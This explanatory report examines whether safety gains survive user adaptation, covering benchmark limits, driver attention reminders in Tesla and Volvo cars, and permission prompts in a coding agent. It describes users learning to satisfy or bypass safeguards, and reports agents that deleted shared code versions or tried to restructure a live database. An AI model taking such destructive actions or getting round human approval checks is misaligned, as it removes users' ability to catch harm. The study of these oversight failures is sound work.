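# Do an AI model's safety properties survive when users adapt to it?

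## What it means for users to adapt, and what fixed tests measure

Developers usually test an AI model for safety before release. They give it a set of requests, count how often it does something harmful, and compare the count with that of earlier models. The result describes a safety property, meaning a measured tendency of a model or product to avoid harm, such as the share of dangerous requests it refuses or how rarely it takes a dangerous action. After release, users learn from experience what the product will and won't do, where it makes mistakes and how much they can leave to it. Adaptation is the resulting change in how they use it. The question is whether a safety property that looked good in testing still keeps harm down once users have adapted.

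One familiar way users adapt is to stop checking the system's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed regular AI users, one of whom checked at first but later stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The tool had not got worse, and if it really was good, the change may even have been reasonable. But this user can now miss a mistake they would have caught in the first week, and testing the tool alone would not reveal that.

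### How a static evaluation works

A static evaluation tests a model on a fixed set of inputs, with no user or with users who have no time to learn the system. It is usually a benchmark, which combines a dataset of requests with a rule for scoring the answers. To build one, researchers pick a kind of harm and write or collect, say, 500 requests that invite it. They run each request through the model, and a person or a second AI model grades each answer as safe or unsafe. If 20 of the 500 answers are unsafe, the failure rate is 4%. Many such tests count refusals, in which the model declines to answer all or part of a request. Anthropic's standard safety evaluations of its model Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, included single harmful requests and harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse. The company compared the results with those of earlier models.

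A 4% failure rate on a fixed test means that this version of the model failed on 4% of these requests, as judged by this grader. It is not the probability that a user will come to harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 89% used fixed data, 81% covered only risks that the designers had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. In 68%, the model answered a single message, so those benchmarks did not measure what happens when a user tries again. Fixed tests are still useful because they allow models to be compared on the same questions and are cheap enough to rerun on every version.

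A benchmark that nobody revises will go out of date even if the model stays the same, because the inputs the model receives change over time and move away from those its developers trained or tested it on. This change is called distribution shift. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, a very small sample, and only one regularly updated theirs. The participants who worked in industry relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback for their companies' own decisions, rather than on published benchmarks, so a weakness in a published test is not necessarily a gap in what a developer knows.

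### Four ways users depart from the test

A user whose request is refused can rephrase it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), an account of why people respond differently to chatbots, describes users learning which phrasings bring useful answers and how to work around a chatbot's limitations. Much of this is innocent. For example, a nurse who is refused an answer about a lethal dose may add that she works on a ward. A request is a jailbreak when its wording or arrangement gets a model to give what its safeguards should withhold. A safeguard is anything developers add to prevent harm, including trained refusals, filters, warnings, permission prompts and lockouts.

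Other users leave and send the same request to another product from the same company, a rival's chatbot, or a downloadable model without filters. The original product's record then looks excellent, even though the harm may have happened elsewhere.

Other users stay and do more. Someone who at first let an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) tidy a folder of test files may later let it work on a live database. Sometimes people take more risk because a safeguard makes the activity feel safer. This is called risk compensation, and researchers have debated it mostly in connection with driving.

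Lastly, users may check the output less. Reliance is the extent to which a user acts on the system's output without checking it, and a user can increase it on purpose to save time. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal, such as a permission prompt that is nearly always safe to approve, and it may happen without the user intending it. Dissanayake and colleagues found both in their interviews. Some people knowingly skipped checks on work that did not matter much, and others noticed they were checking less only after something had gone wrong.

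### A formula for harm

All four kinds of adaptation have a place in one formula. Let H be the number of harmful failures that get through in some period, say a month:

H = N × Σ D(x) · f(x) · (1 − c(x))

Here N is the number of uses in the period, x is a type of request, and D(x) is the share of all uses that belong to that type. The model's failure rate on that type is f(x), and the catch rate c(x) is the share of the system's harmful outputs or actions that the human stops. The sign Σ means that the products for all types of request are added together.

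A static evaluation estimates f on a fixed D that the evaluator chose, but users change N, D and c. Rewording a request changes D, because the reworded request is a different x, perhaps one on which the model fails more often. Riskier tasks also change D, heavier use raises N, and less checking lowers c. Moving to a rival lowers N for one product and raises it for another, so showing that harm has fallen would require adding up H across services. The formula also gives every failure equal weight. Multiplying each term by a severity would fix that in principle, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity.

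It is easy to underestimate how much D matters. Yu and colleagues propose a shorter calculation, failure rate times prevalence, and give figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 84.8% of its sexual ones. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, self-harm requests had a prevalence of 0.05% and sexual requests 5.93%. Multiplying the failure rates by these prevalences gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request and about 900 unrefused sexual requests per 100,000 queries. The failure rates differ by a factor of 7 and the prevalences by a factor of nearly 120, so most of the gap comes from what people ask rather than how well the model refuses.

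OpenAI researchers have checked directly whether the choice of D affects predictions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared two ways of forecasting how often new models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave in real use. One used a fixed set of difficult prompts that had tripped up earlier models. The other replayed recent real conversations up to a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts gave the right direction of change 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, and the replayed conversations 92%. (When it came to predicting exact rates for one model, GPT-5.4, the replay did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.)

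The replay method still holds users' behaviour fixed, because the people in those conversations were talking to the previous model. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that "usage distributions are not fixed" and that the method may miss how user and model adapt to each other over several turns. However, their breakdown of the errors counts against the idea that requests change drastically between neighbouring releases. The worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, mostly because the replay set-up did not match the real product. With a perfect set-up, the largest error from the shift in users' requests would have been a factor of about 2.5. This result has no bearing on N or c, since the graders looked only at the model's replies.

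For deliberate misuse, c is zero unless someone else intervenes, because a person who wants instructions for a weapon will not stop the output. A moderator might review suspicious accounts, for example, or a supplier might decline to sell a chemical.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model fails in 10 of every 1,000 uses and users catch half of the failures, so 5 get through. The developer then releases a new model that fails in only 4 of every 1,000 uses, which a static evaluation would measure as a 60% reduction in failures. But the new model is right so often that users check it less carefully and catch only 10% of its failures, so 3.6 get through, 28% fewer than before. If people also use the new model twice as much, 2,000 uses produce 8 failures and 7.2 get through, which is more than the 5 that got through with the old model.

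Laxer checking alone could not have brought the total back to 5, because only 4 failures would have got through even if users had stopped checking entirely. In general, a drop in checking can multiply the harm by at most 1/(1 − c), where c is the original catch rate. That limit is 2 if users used to catch half of the failures, and 10 if they used to catch 90%. A safety gain is therefore most vulnerable where users used to catch the largest share of failures. In the example, use would also have to grow, and growth of 39% would be enough to bring the total back to 5.

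The rise in H from 5 to 7.2 may also not leave the world worse off. Harm per 1,000 uses fell from 5 to 3.6, and the overall effect depends on what people would otherwise have done in the extra 1,000 cases. If they would have turned to a less reliable source, overall harm could fall even though H rose for this product.

Research outside AI supports the assumption that people catch a smaller share of failures when failures become rarer. Psychologists who study visual search have found that the rarer a target is, the more often people miss it when it does appear, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are prone to it. In an artificial baggage-screening task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, cutting the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% raised the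 miss rate fourfold. Similarly, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people monitoring an automated system detected more of its failures when it was less reliable, although they still did worse than people doing the task by hand. These experiments make the direction of the effect plausible, but they don't justify the 10%, because reading an AI's draft is not much like searching an X-ray and a fall from 50% to 1% is far steeper than one from 10 failures per 1,000 to 4.

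H is a team-level outcome, meaning the result that a person and an AI system produce together. In *Position*, which argues for evaluating people and AI together, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) say that a standalone test "answers a different question" from a test of the team. They cite earlier work in which making a system as accurate as possible on its own could worsen the team's results, because people struggled to predict when the system would be wrong. They recommend using standalone tests for quick screening and tests with real participants, which are slower and more expensive, mainly for systems close to deployment. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that static benchmarks cannot capture harms that emerge over sustained interaction. Interactive evaluations, in which people use the system, partly address this problem, but a participant who spends an hour with a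 chatbot has had little time to form habits.

### Learning, or different people?

Average behaviour can change even when no individual changes. Suppose 100 users each make risky requests 10% of the time, and 100 newcomers arrive who do so 30% of the time. If everyone is equally active, the average doubles to 20%. This is a composition effect. It differs from individual learning, where the same people behave differently after using the system.

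Telling individual learning apart from a composition effect, which is a change in who the users are, takes records that follow the same people over time. Individual learning would appear as a change in each person's behavior among users who joined at the same time, and it should remain after researchers account for people who quit. With a composition effect, people who joined in September would already behave differently in their first week from how those who joined in April behaved in theirs. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, had such records for about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot. They found that the population changed about three times as much as individuals did over the same period, and they attribute the population's change to new users with different habits.

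Comparing newer and longer-term users at a single point in time cannot show whether people improve with experience, however large the sample. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for its chatbot at least six months earlier had successful conversations more often than newer users, by about 5 percentage points, and by about 3 when it compared people doing the same narrow task. The longer-term users may have learned from experience, but the company points out that early adopters may have been more skilled from the start and that those who got poor results may have already left.

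The distinction makes no immediate difference to H, since harm from a new user counts the same as harm from an existing one, but it matters for prediction. A developer can allow for new kinds of users by testing on more recent requests. If existing users change because of the safeguard, however, no sample of requests from before its introduction will contain the change. To show that the safeguard was the cause, researchers need to compare these users over time with similar users who did not get the safeguard, or who got it later. Without that comparison, they can't rule out other causes, because habits also shift with the seasons, the news and users' tasks.

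### When adaptation helps

People also learn from experience where a system is weak. A user who has seen a chatbot invent a reference may look up every reference from then on, which raises c where f is high. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how people check AI advice, draws on earlier findings that people check an automated aid more after seeing it make errors. It also treats it as sensible to copy an assistant that has always been right. Checking takes time, and a person who stops rereading harmless drafts can use that time to check the few outputs that could do damage. A lower average catch rate can therefore occur alongside less harm, provided that people have shifted their checking to those outputs.

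A programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that users become more alert after seeing an AI agent fail, but that a single good result can undo this. The agent sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect, an error that the available checks did not reveal. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did a task correctly in between. The numbers are small, though the gap is wide.

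Developers also watch users and respond by patching jailbreaks, loosening refusals that annoy people and redesigning prompts that everyone clicks through. This two-way adaptation is called co-adaptation, and there is little evidence on it. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, found only seven works in which people and AI adapted to each other, and almost none that measured whether the combination got better over time.

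### Three questions for every case

The cases range from driver assistance to medical advice. They have little in common except that someone added a safeguard or improved a system, and people kept using it. The same three questions apply to each case.

1. Did users adapt? The best evidence is a change in the same people, set against comparable people without the safeguard. A shift in the average is weaker evidence, because new users could have produced it.
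2. Did the safety gain survive? It may survive whole, shrink, vanish or reverse. Answering this properly requires H or something close to it, such as crashes or defects that reached customers. Many studies measure only one ingredient, most often c or the wording of requests, and a change in one ingredient does not fix the total.
3. Would a static evaluation have predicted the result? A test could give the right direction and the wrong size, as in the worked example before use doubled. It could also be right by luck, if users changed in ways that happened to cancel out.

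## Drivers and the attention reminders in partly automated cars

Researchers were debating whether drivers cancel out the benefits of safety devices in their cars long before people worried about chatbots. Partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road, gives drivers a new way to do this, because they can stop watching. Car makers therefore add reminders for inattentive drivers to take hold of the wheel, but drivers also learn how the reminders work.

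### The dispute over risk compensation

The economist Sam Peltzman started the dispute with *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a study of the first American car safety rules, from 1966, which required seat belts and other safety devices. He reported signs that drivers had taken more risks since the rules came in. He used accident data from before the rules to project the death rate without them, and compared it with the actual rate. According to a literature review, Vrolix's *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (2006), he concluded that the rules had not lowered the highway death rate, and that part of the burden of accidents had moved from drivers to pedestrians.

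Peltzman's explanation was that drivers weigh the benefits of speed against the danger. A seat belt makes driving at any given speed less dangerous, so they drive faster. On this account, the extra speed offsets some of the belt's protection, but drivers need not end up in more danger than before. The theory doesn't predict how much of the protection is lost.

A seat belt protects only the person wearing it. If belted drivers become more reckless, pedestrians face more danger with no added protection, so a rise in pedestrian deaths after a belt law is a sign of compensation.

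To cancel a safety device's benefit completely, drivers have to compensate by a larger percentage than the device cuts harm. If a device cuts harm per mile by 20%, each mile does 80% of the harm it used to, so drivers would have to cover 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many miles, or 25% more, to bring total harm back to its old level. Driving that is 25% more dangerous per mile would have the same effect. In general, a rise in exposure of r/(1 − r) cancels a cut of r. For a cut of 5% that is about 5.3%, and for a cut of 50% exposure has to double. The 20% is an engineering estimate, the equivalent of a static evaluation of an AI model. Such estimates assume that road users go on behaving exactly as they did before, as the traffic-safety site Science Serving Society explains.

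Peltzman's result did not hold up well. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited other researchers' findings that belts and the new car designs substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, used a longer run of data and found some compensation, but the protection from the devices far outweighed it. In Peltzman and Strong's interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls the 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work". He still defends the basic theory and says the open question is how large the response is in each case.

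The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim. In his theory of risk homeostasis, drivers have a target level of risk, keep comparing it with the risk they feel, and adjust their driving until the two match. If a new device makes them feel safer than their target, they take more risks until the difference is gone, so compensation is practically complete. On this view, only measures that lower the target can work for long. An article on the theory in the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) therefore recommends programmes that increase people's desire to be alive and healthy, in preference to technological fixes.

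Supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, but accident rates were back at their previous level within a year, supposedly because drivers took great care until the change stopped feeling dangerous. But the theory is very hard to test. In a set of slides, Masliah (2018) relays an objection from the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik. Under the theory, if accidents stay the same after a safety measure, the target hasn't changed, and if they fall, the target must have changed. No result could count against the theory unless someone can measure the target separately, and Wilde does not say how to do that.

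### Taxis, number plates and seat-belt laws

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. They performed very well on test tracks but disappointingly on the road, which made them a natural test of risk compensation. The best-designed study, *Improved safety through improved technical measures* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994), randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without ABS, so careful drivers couldn't pick the safer cars. Vrolix reports that the cabs with ABS had slightly more accidents, though the difference wasn't significant. Their drivers also went faster, cornered more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and got into more near-collisions.

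The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looked for the same thing among ordinary drivers. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) used speed guns and video cameras on bridges over four Ohio highways, and traced number plates to learn which cars had ABS. Cars with ABS were slightly faster on average, but the difference was not significant on either dry or wet roads. The researchers concluded that drivers were not adapting to ABS in real-world driving.

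I would not read this as a flat contradiction of Munich.

Many drivers knew too little about ABS to adapt to it. In a telephone survey for the same research programme, 18% did not know whether their own car had it. Mazzae and colleagues describe an earlier test-track experiment in which drivers with ABS went significantly faster only if they had practised hard braking first, and taxi drivers get plenty of that practice. The Ohio study also measured only speed, so it would have missed any change in how closely drivers followed the car in front. Vrolix cites observations of taxis in Oslo, where drivers with ABS left a gap of 2.2 seconds and drivers without it left 2.8.

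The evidence on seat belts moved the other way, from showing that drivers compensate by taking more risks towards showing little or no compensation. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most earlier tests had found compensation but relied on aggregate data, such as national totals. A typical result came from Britain, which made belts compulsory in 1983. Casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. The researchers left open whether other factors were responsible.

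American states passed their seat belt laws in different years, so researchers can estimate the laws' effects more reliably by comparing states that had a new law with states that did not. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant evidence that drivers compensated by driving less carefully. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars, while deaths among pedestrians and cyclists hardly changed. A few versions of the analysis, including some that gave more weight to populous states, did show more deaths outside the car, so compensation may still offset a small part of the benefit.

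Complete compensation is much harder to reconcile with these figures. Anderson and colleagues found that the benefit grew from about 5% in the year a seat belt law took effect to about 8% after four years or more. If drivers had gradually returned to a fixed target level of risk, the benefit should have faded as they got used to their belts.

Compensation therefore seems to depend on the device. In a 2000 lecture, Hedlund described it as people "using up" added safety through riskier actions, and proposed four conditions for it. Drivers must notice the measure, it must affect them by changing either the task of driving or how safe they feel, they must have a motive to behave differently, and they must be free to do so. A seat belt is easy to notice but doesn't change how the car handles, whereas a driver who brakes hard can feel what ABS does.

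Partial automation meets all four conditions about as fully as anything in a car could. The driver sees the wheel turn by itself, most of the work disappears, and a phone is within reach. The fourth condition is freedom, which attention reminders are meant to restrict.

### Fourteen drivers new to Autopilot

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people as they got used to such reminders. The researchers came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit American research organisation. Each volunteer drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month. None had used partial automation before, and all received about 90 minutes of training. Cameras recorded their faces, their hands and the road.

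Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. At the time it judged whether drivers were attentive with a sensor in the steering wheel that registered turning force. A hand resting still on the wheel did not count, and a knee that nudged it did. When the sensor registered nothing for long enough, the car went through a sequence:

1. A small icon of grey hands on a wheel appears on the central display, with a flashing blue light and a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. There is no sound.
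2. The hands turn red, the light flashes faster and a tone sounds once.
3. The tone sounds twice.
4. A large red icon appears, the tone becomes continuous and the car slows down. Autopilot then stays unavailable for the rest of the trip, which is the lockout.

The driver could end the sequence by nudging the wheel, turning a dial on it or pressing a stalk. The first stage lasted up to about 15 seconds, although the car sometimes skipped ahead. Mueller and colleagues counted an alert as escalated if it went beyond the first stage.

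Over the month, the volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts, 98% of which ended at the first stage. The pattern of alerts changed quickly.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
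| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
| Lockouts, total | 9 | 1 |

The rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%, while the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26%. By the fourth week, drivers were setting off an alert about every three miles, or every three minutes at 60 miles an hour. During first-stage alerts and the ten seconds before and after them, drivers also spent more time with both hands off the wheel (up 33 percentage points), looking away from the road (up 9 points) and doing things unrelated to driving (up 9 points). After an alert ended, they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in the first week.

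Mueller and colleagues infer that drivers had learned the timing of the sequence of reminders. Early on, drivers sometimes ignored the road for so long that the car escalated its reminders. Later, they looked away more often but for shorter periods, and responded before the unpleasant stages began.

Drivers with their hands off the wheel took as long to respond to the reminders in week 4 as in week 1, so there is little sign of habituation, the usual worry about approval requests in coding agents. The drivers still noticed the reminders but had learned how little the reminders required.

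### Why fewer escalations can mislead

A company that tracked only escalations and lockouts would conclude that its safeguard was working better every week. It would be partly right, because fewer escalations usually mean fewer long lapses of attention. Escalation usually happens after a driver has gone many seconds without responding, and Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which longer lapses carried a greater risk of a crash.

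But an escalation records a failure to answer the alert, and a driver can answer it without looking up. The first-stage alerts give some evidence about attention, though many of the early ones were close to false alarms, set off by people who were holding the wheel but not moving it. Combining the alert rate with the share that began with a hand on the wheel gives roughly 210 alerts per 1,000 miles with a hand on the wheel and 52 with both hands off in week 1. In week 4 there were about 142 and 189, so alerts with both hands off had become more than three times as frequent. This increase rules out one innocent explanation, that drivers had merely learned to move the wheel while holding it, because that would have removed false alarms without adding hands-off driving.

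The total time under alert did not fall either. Multiplying the rates by the average lengths gives roughly 970 seconds per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 1,040 in week 4, counting both kinds of alert. Escalations fell steeply, but this made little difference to the total because they were already rare in week 1.

Neither calculation gives the effect on crashes, which depends on the catch rate, here the share of the car's dangerous mistakes that the driver corrects in time. The study did not measure that rate. Several short glances at a phone may be safer than one long one. But according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), short lapses can become so frequent that the periods of supposed attention between them have little value.

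A static evaluation would have missed the change in how drivers used the seconds before the second stage. A technician who took their hands off the wheel and timed each stage could confirm that the reminders worked as designed, and would get the same result in week 4 as in week 1 if the software was the same.

Human-factors researchers have described the underlying problem for decades. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" to mean relying on automation too much and "disuse" to mean neglecting automation that would help. In a review, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated system, arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. On this view, partial automation is a difficult case because it frees the driver's hands for tasks that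 compete for attention.

### What the lockouts show

Sixteen alert sequences ended in a lockout, 12 of them from one driver and four from three others. Ten drivers had none. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the following weeks. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip deters serious misuse, especially among people prone to it.

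That may well be true, but one driver accounts for most of the fall. That driver tried to turn Autopilot back on after three of the 12 lockouts, once two seconds later, and two other drivers also tried after theirs. These drivers may not have understood what had happened. Some lockouts may also have had little to do with deliberate misuse, because in eight of the nine sequences where the video was clear enough to tell, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the first alert appeared.

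All 14 drivers had the reminders, so the study can't show how they would have behaved without them, though they might have been even less attentive. It also can't separate the effect of getting used to Autopilot from that of getting used to an unfamiliar car. The cars ran 12 versions of Tesla's software during the study, the video was often too poor to show where a driver was looking, and the researchers examined only the periods around alerts, not whole trips. One month is also too short to tell whether the drivers' habits had settled by week 4.

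Mueller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that if people learn the limits of a safeguard this fast, a robust one can teach them safer habits. They suggest that reminders might start earlier and escalate faster, and that the car might take account of how often a driver has recently set them off, so that someone who triggers a first-stage alert every three miles no longer gets the same mild response each time. Nobody in the study drove with such a system, so the proposal is untested. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, was blunter, saying the existing design trains people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

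### Volvo drivers, and one group that did not need time

Two studies of Volvo's Pilot Assist, a similar system, make it less likely that the Autopilot result was specific to Tesla. Unlike the Tesla study, they also compared each person's driving with and without the automation. The earlier one, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), followed ten people for a month in a Volvo S90. IIHS later corrected errors in its video coding and recalculated the results. The corrected figures show that drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. With only ten drivers, the second ratio could be so large because drivers very rarely took both hands off the wheel at first, so the direction of the change is more informative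 than its size.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, extended the comparison to 29 people in three groups. All had to keep their hands on the wheel, but the software differed between groups. Group A drove before Volvo updated the system, group B after it improved the lane-centring, and group C after it also changed the attention reminders. Much as expected, groups A and B were more likely to be distracted or to drive hands-free with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month than in the first.

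Group C was distracted from the start. According to IIHS, its nine members spent more than 30% of their time with Pilot Assist on activities such as eating, grooming or using a phone, and they were no more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. They were less attentive than when they drove without the system, but someone looking only for change over time would conclude that they had not adapted.

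The study can't separate the effect of the updated reminders from that of recruitment, because the researchers changed both for group C. Drivers in this group did a lot of highway driving, where Pilot Assist works best. Reagan and colleagues suggest that this exposure may have brought the distraction on sooner. It is equally possible that people with long, dull commutes were readier to pick up a phone in the first place. The study does show that testers don't always need to wait for habits to form. A test in the first two weeks would have found most of the problem in drivers like these, but would have understated it in groups A and B.

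### Monitoring and regulation since then

Letting drivers share the steering may also keep them involved. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller surveyed 1,260 regular users of four systems. Ford's and Nissan's stay on when the driver steers a little within the lane, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop steering. Owners watched a video in which their car was about to pass a pickup towing a trailer that strayed close to their lane. Those whose systems allowed shared steering were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the trailer was weaving.

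The comparison relies on survey answers, and Ford buyers may differ from Tesla buyers. But each side included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that didn't, so that feature is less likely to explain the difference. Mueller's explanation is that drivers hesitate to intervene if they then have to keep switching the system back on. If so, a small design choice affects the catch rate, even without an alert that drivers could learn to satisfy.

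IIHS was already testing cars for shared steering when Mueller ran the survey. By 2024 it had begun to rate the safeguards in partly automated cars, and one of its procedures checks whether a system tolerates a gentle steering movement within the lane. This static test can't measure how drivers will behave after a month, but it can reward features that seem to help once drivers have had time to adapt, which is probably the most a test of the car alone can do. Official American guidance was further behind. Mueller and colleagues described NHTSA's advice on how driver assistance should communicate with drivers as almost a decade out of date, though the agency had begun a multi-year study of existing safeguards.

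Drivers were still getting past the monitoring in 2026. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that an American congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. By then, Europe had approved Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver assistance system, on the basis of a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes the request as a call for action against misuse of both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The 43 cases show that the safeguards can fail badly, but not how often, because nobody knows how many attentive drivers the same cameras would have recorded.

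Counts of crash investigations have a similar gap. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance, including one in June 2026 in which a car hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). This count can rise as more cars cover more miles, even if each mile becomes safer. It also doesn't show who or what was at fault. In one case, federal investigators established that the driver had overridden the system, Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

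To find out whether the reminders reduce harm, researchers would need to know the number of crashes per mile with the system on, the number over comparable miles without it, and what drivers did in the seconds before each crash. Much of this data is not public. For example, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) relied on partly redacted federal records to report three further fatal crashes in November.

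## Permission prompts in a coding agent

A driver can satisfy Autopilot's reminders by nudging the wheel, but a permission prompt takes more effort to answer properly because the user has to judge whether a particular action is safe. These prompts are a standard safeguard in coding agents, AI systems that do programming work on their own. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads and edits the project's files, runs commands on the user's computer and chooses its next step based on the results. Before a step that could do damage, the agent pauses, displays the command and proceeds only if the user approves.

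This arrangement makes the user the last check, so if the model misjudges a task and proposes something harmful, the harm happens only if the user approves it. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of such misjudgements. Examples in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* include an agent that misread an instruction and deleted versions of a project's code from a shared server, and another that tried to restructure a live database.

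In the formula for harm, a permission prompt works through c, the catch rate, which depends on whether users read it.

### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and infers that many do so by reflex. That may be right, but the figure is weak evidence for it, because when dangerous commands are rare, the approval rate is nearly the same whether users catch all of them or none. If one prompt in 1,000 showed a dangerous command, a user who read every prompt and rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%, and a user who clicked "approve" without reading would approve 100%.

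Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. But they often reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger. Plans are also easier to judge than most other prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while single-line commands, which account for most prompts in commercial products, give the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command to run a setup script, which looks routine even though approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

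Many users have arranged not to see the prompts. Claude Code lets them write standing permissions that approve a type of command in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. Few of these users had kept to narrow rules. Anthropic found that 5% of users had allowed every shell command and another 43% had allowed a whole programming language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent in practice. 25% of interactive sessions also started in a mode that bypasses the checks.

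The share of users with a standing permission rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. The growth probably came from existing users, each of whom needs to write a rule only once. A change in the mix of users is an unlikely explanation, because new users normally start without such rules, so an influx of them should slow the growth.

Some evidence suggests that switching off permission prompts leads to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched approval off, and in 31 the prompt appeared but told the user too little. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often people switched the prompts off without harm.

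### One dangerous command in each session

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

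The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Those who saw it early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts rejected it about 5% of the time.

Habituation would produce a fall like this, but the experiment did not record anyone becoming less careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. If the experimenters had picked the moment of the swap at random for each tester, the difference would be a fair estimate of the earlier prompts' effect on the average person. But the company reports only that the swap came partway through. Someone who clicks without reading gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who stops to think, so careless testers could be overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts, even if nobody's habits had changed.

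Repeating the test on the same people would answer the question. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar test for firms that rely on human approval, in which they plant harmless but materially wrong proposals, block them before they take effect, and measure whether reviewers notice. For now, the nearest evidence about change within a person comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which reports that reviewers of finished code approved more of agents' work as they gained experience.

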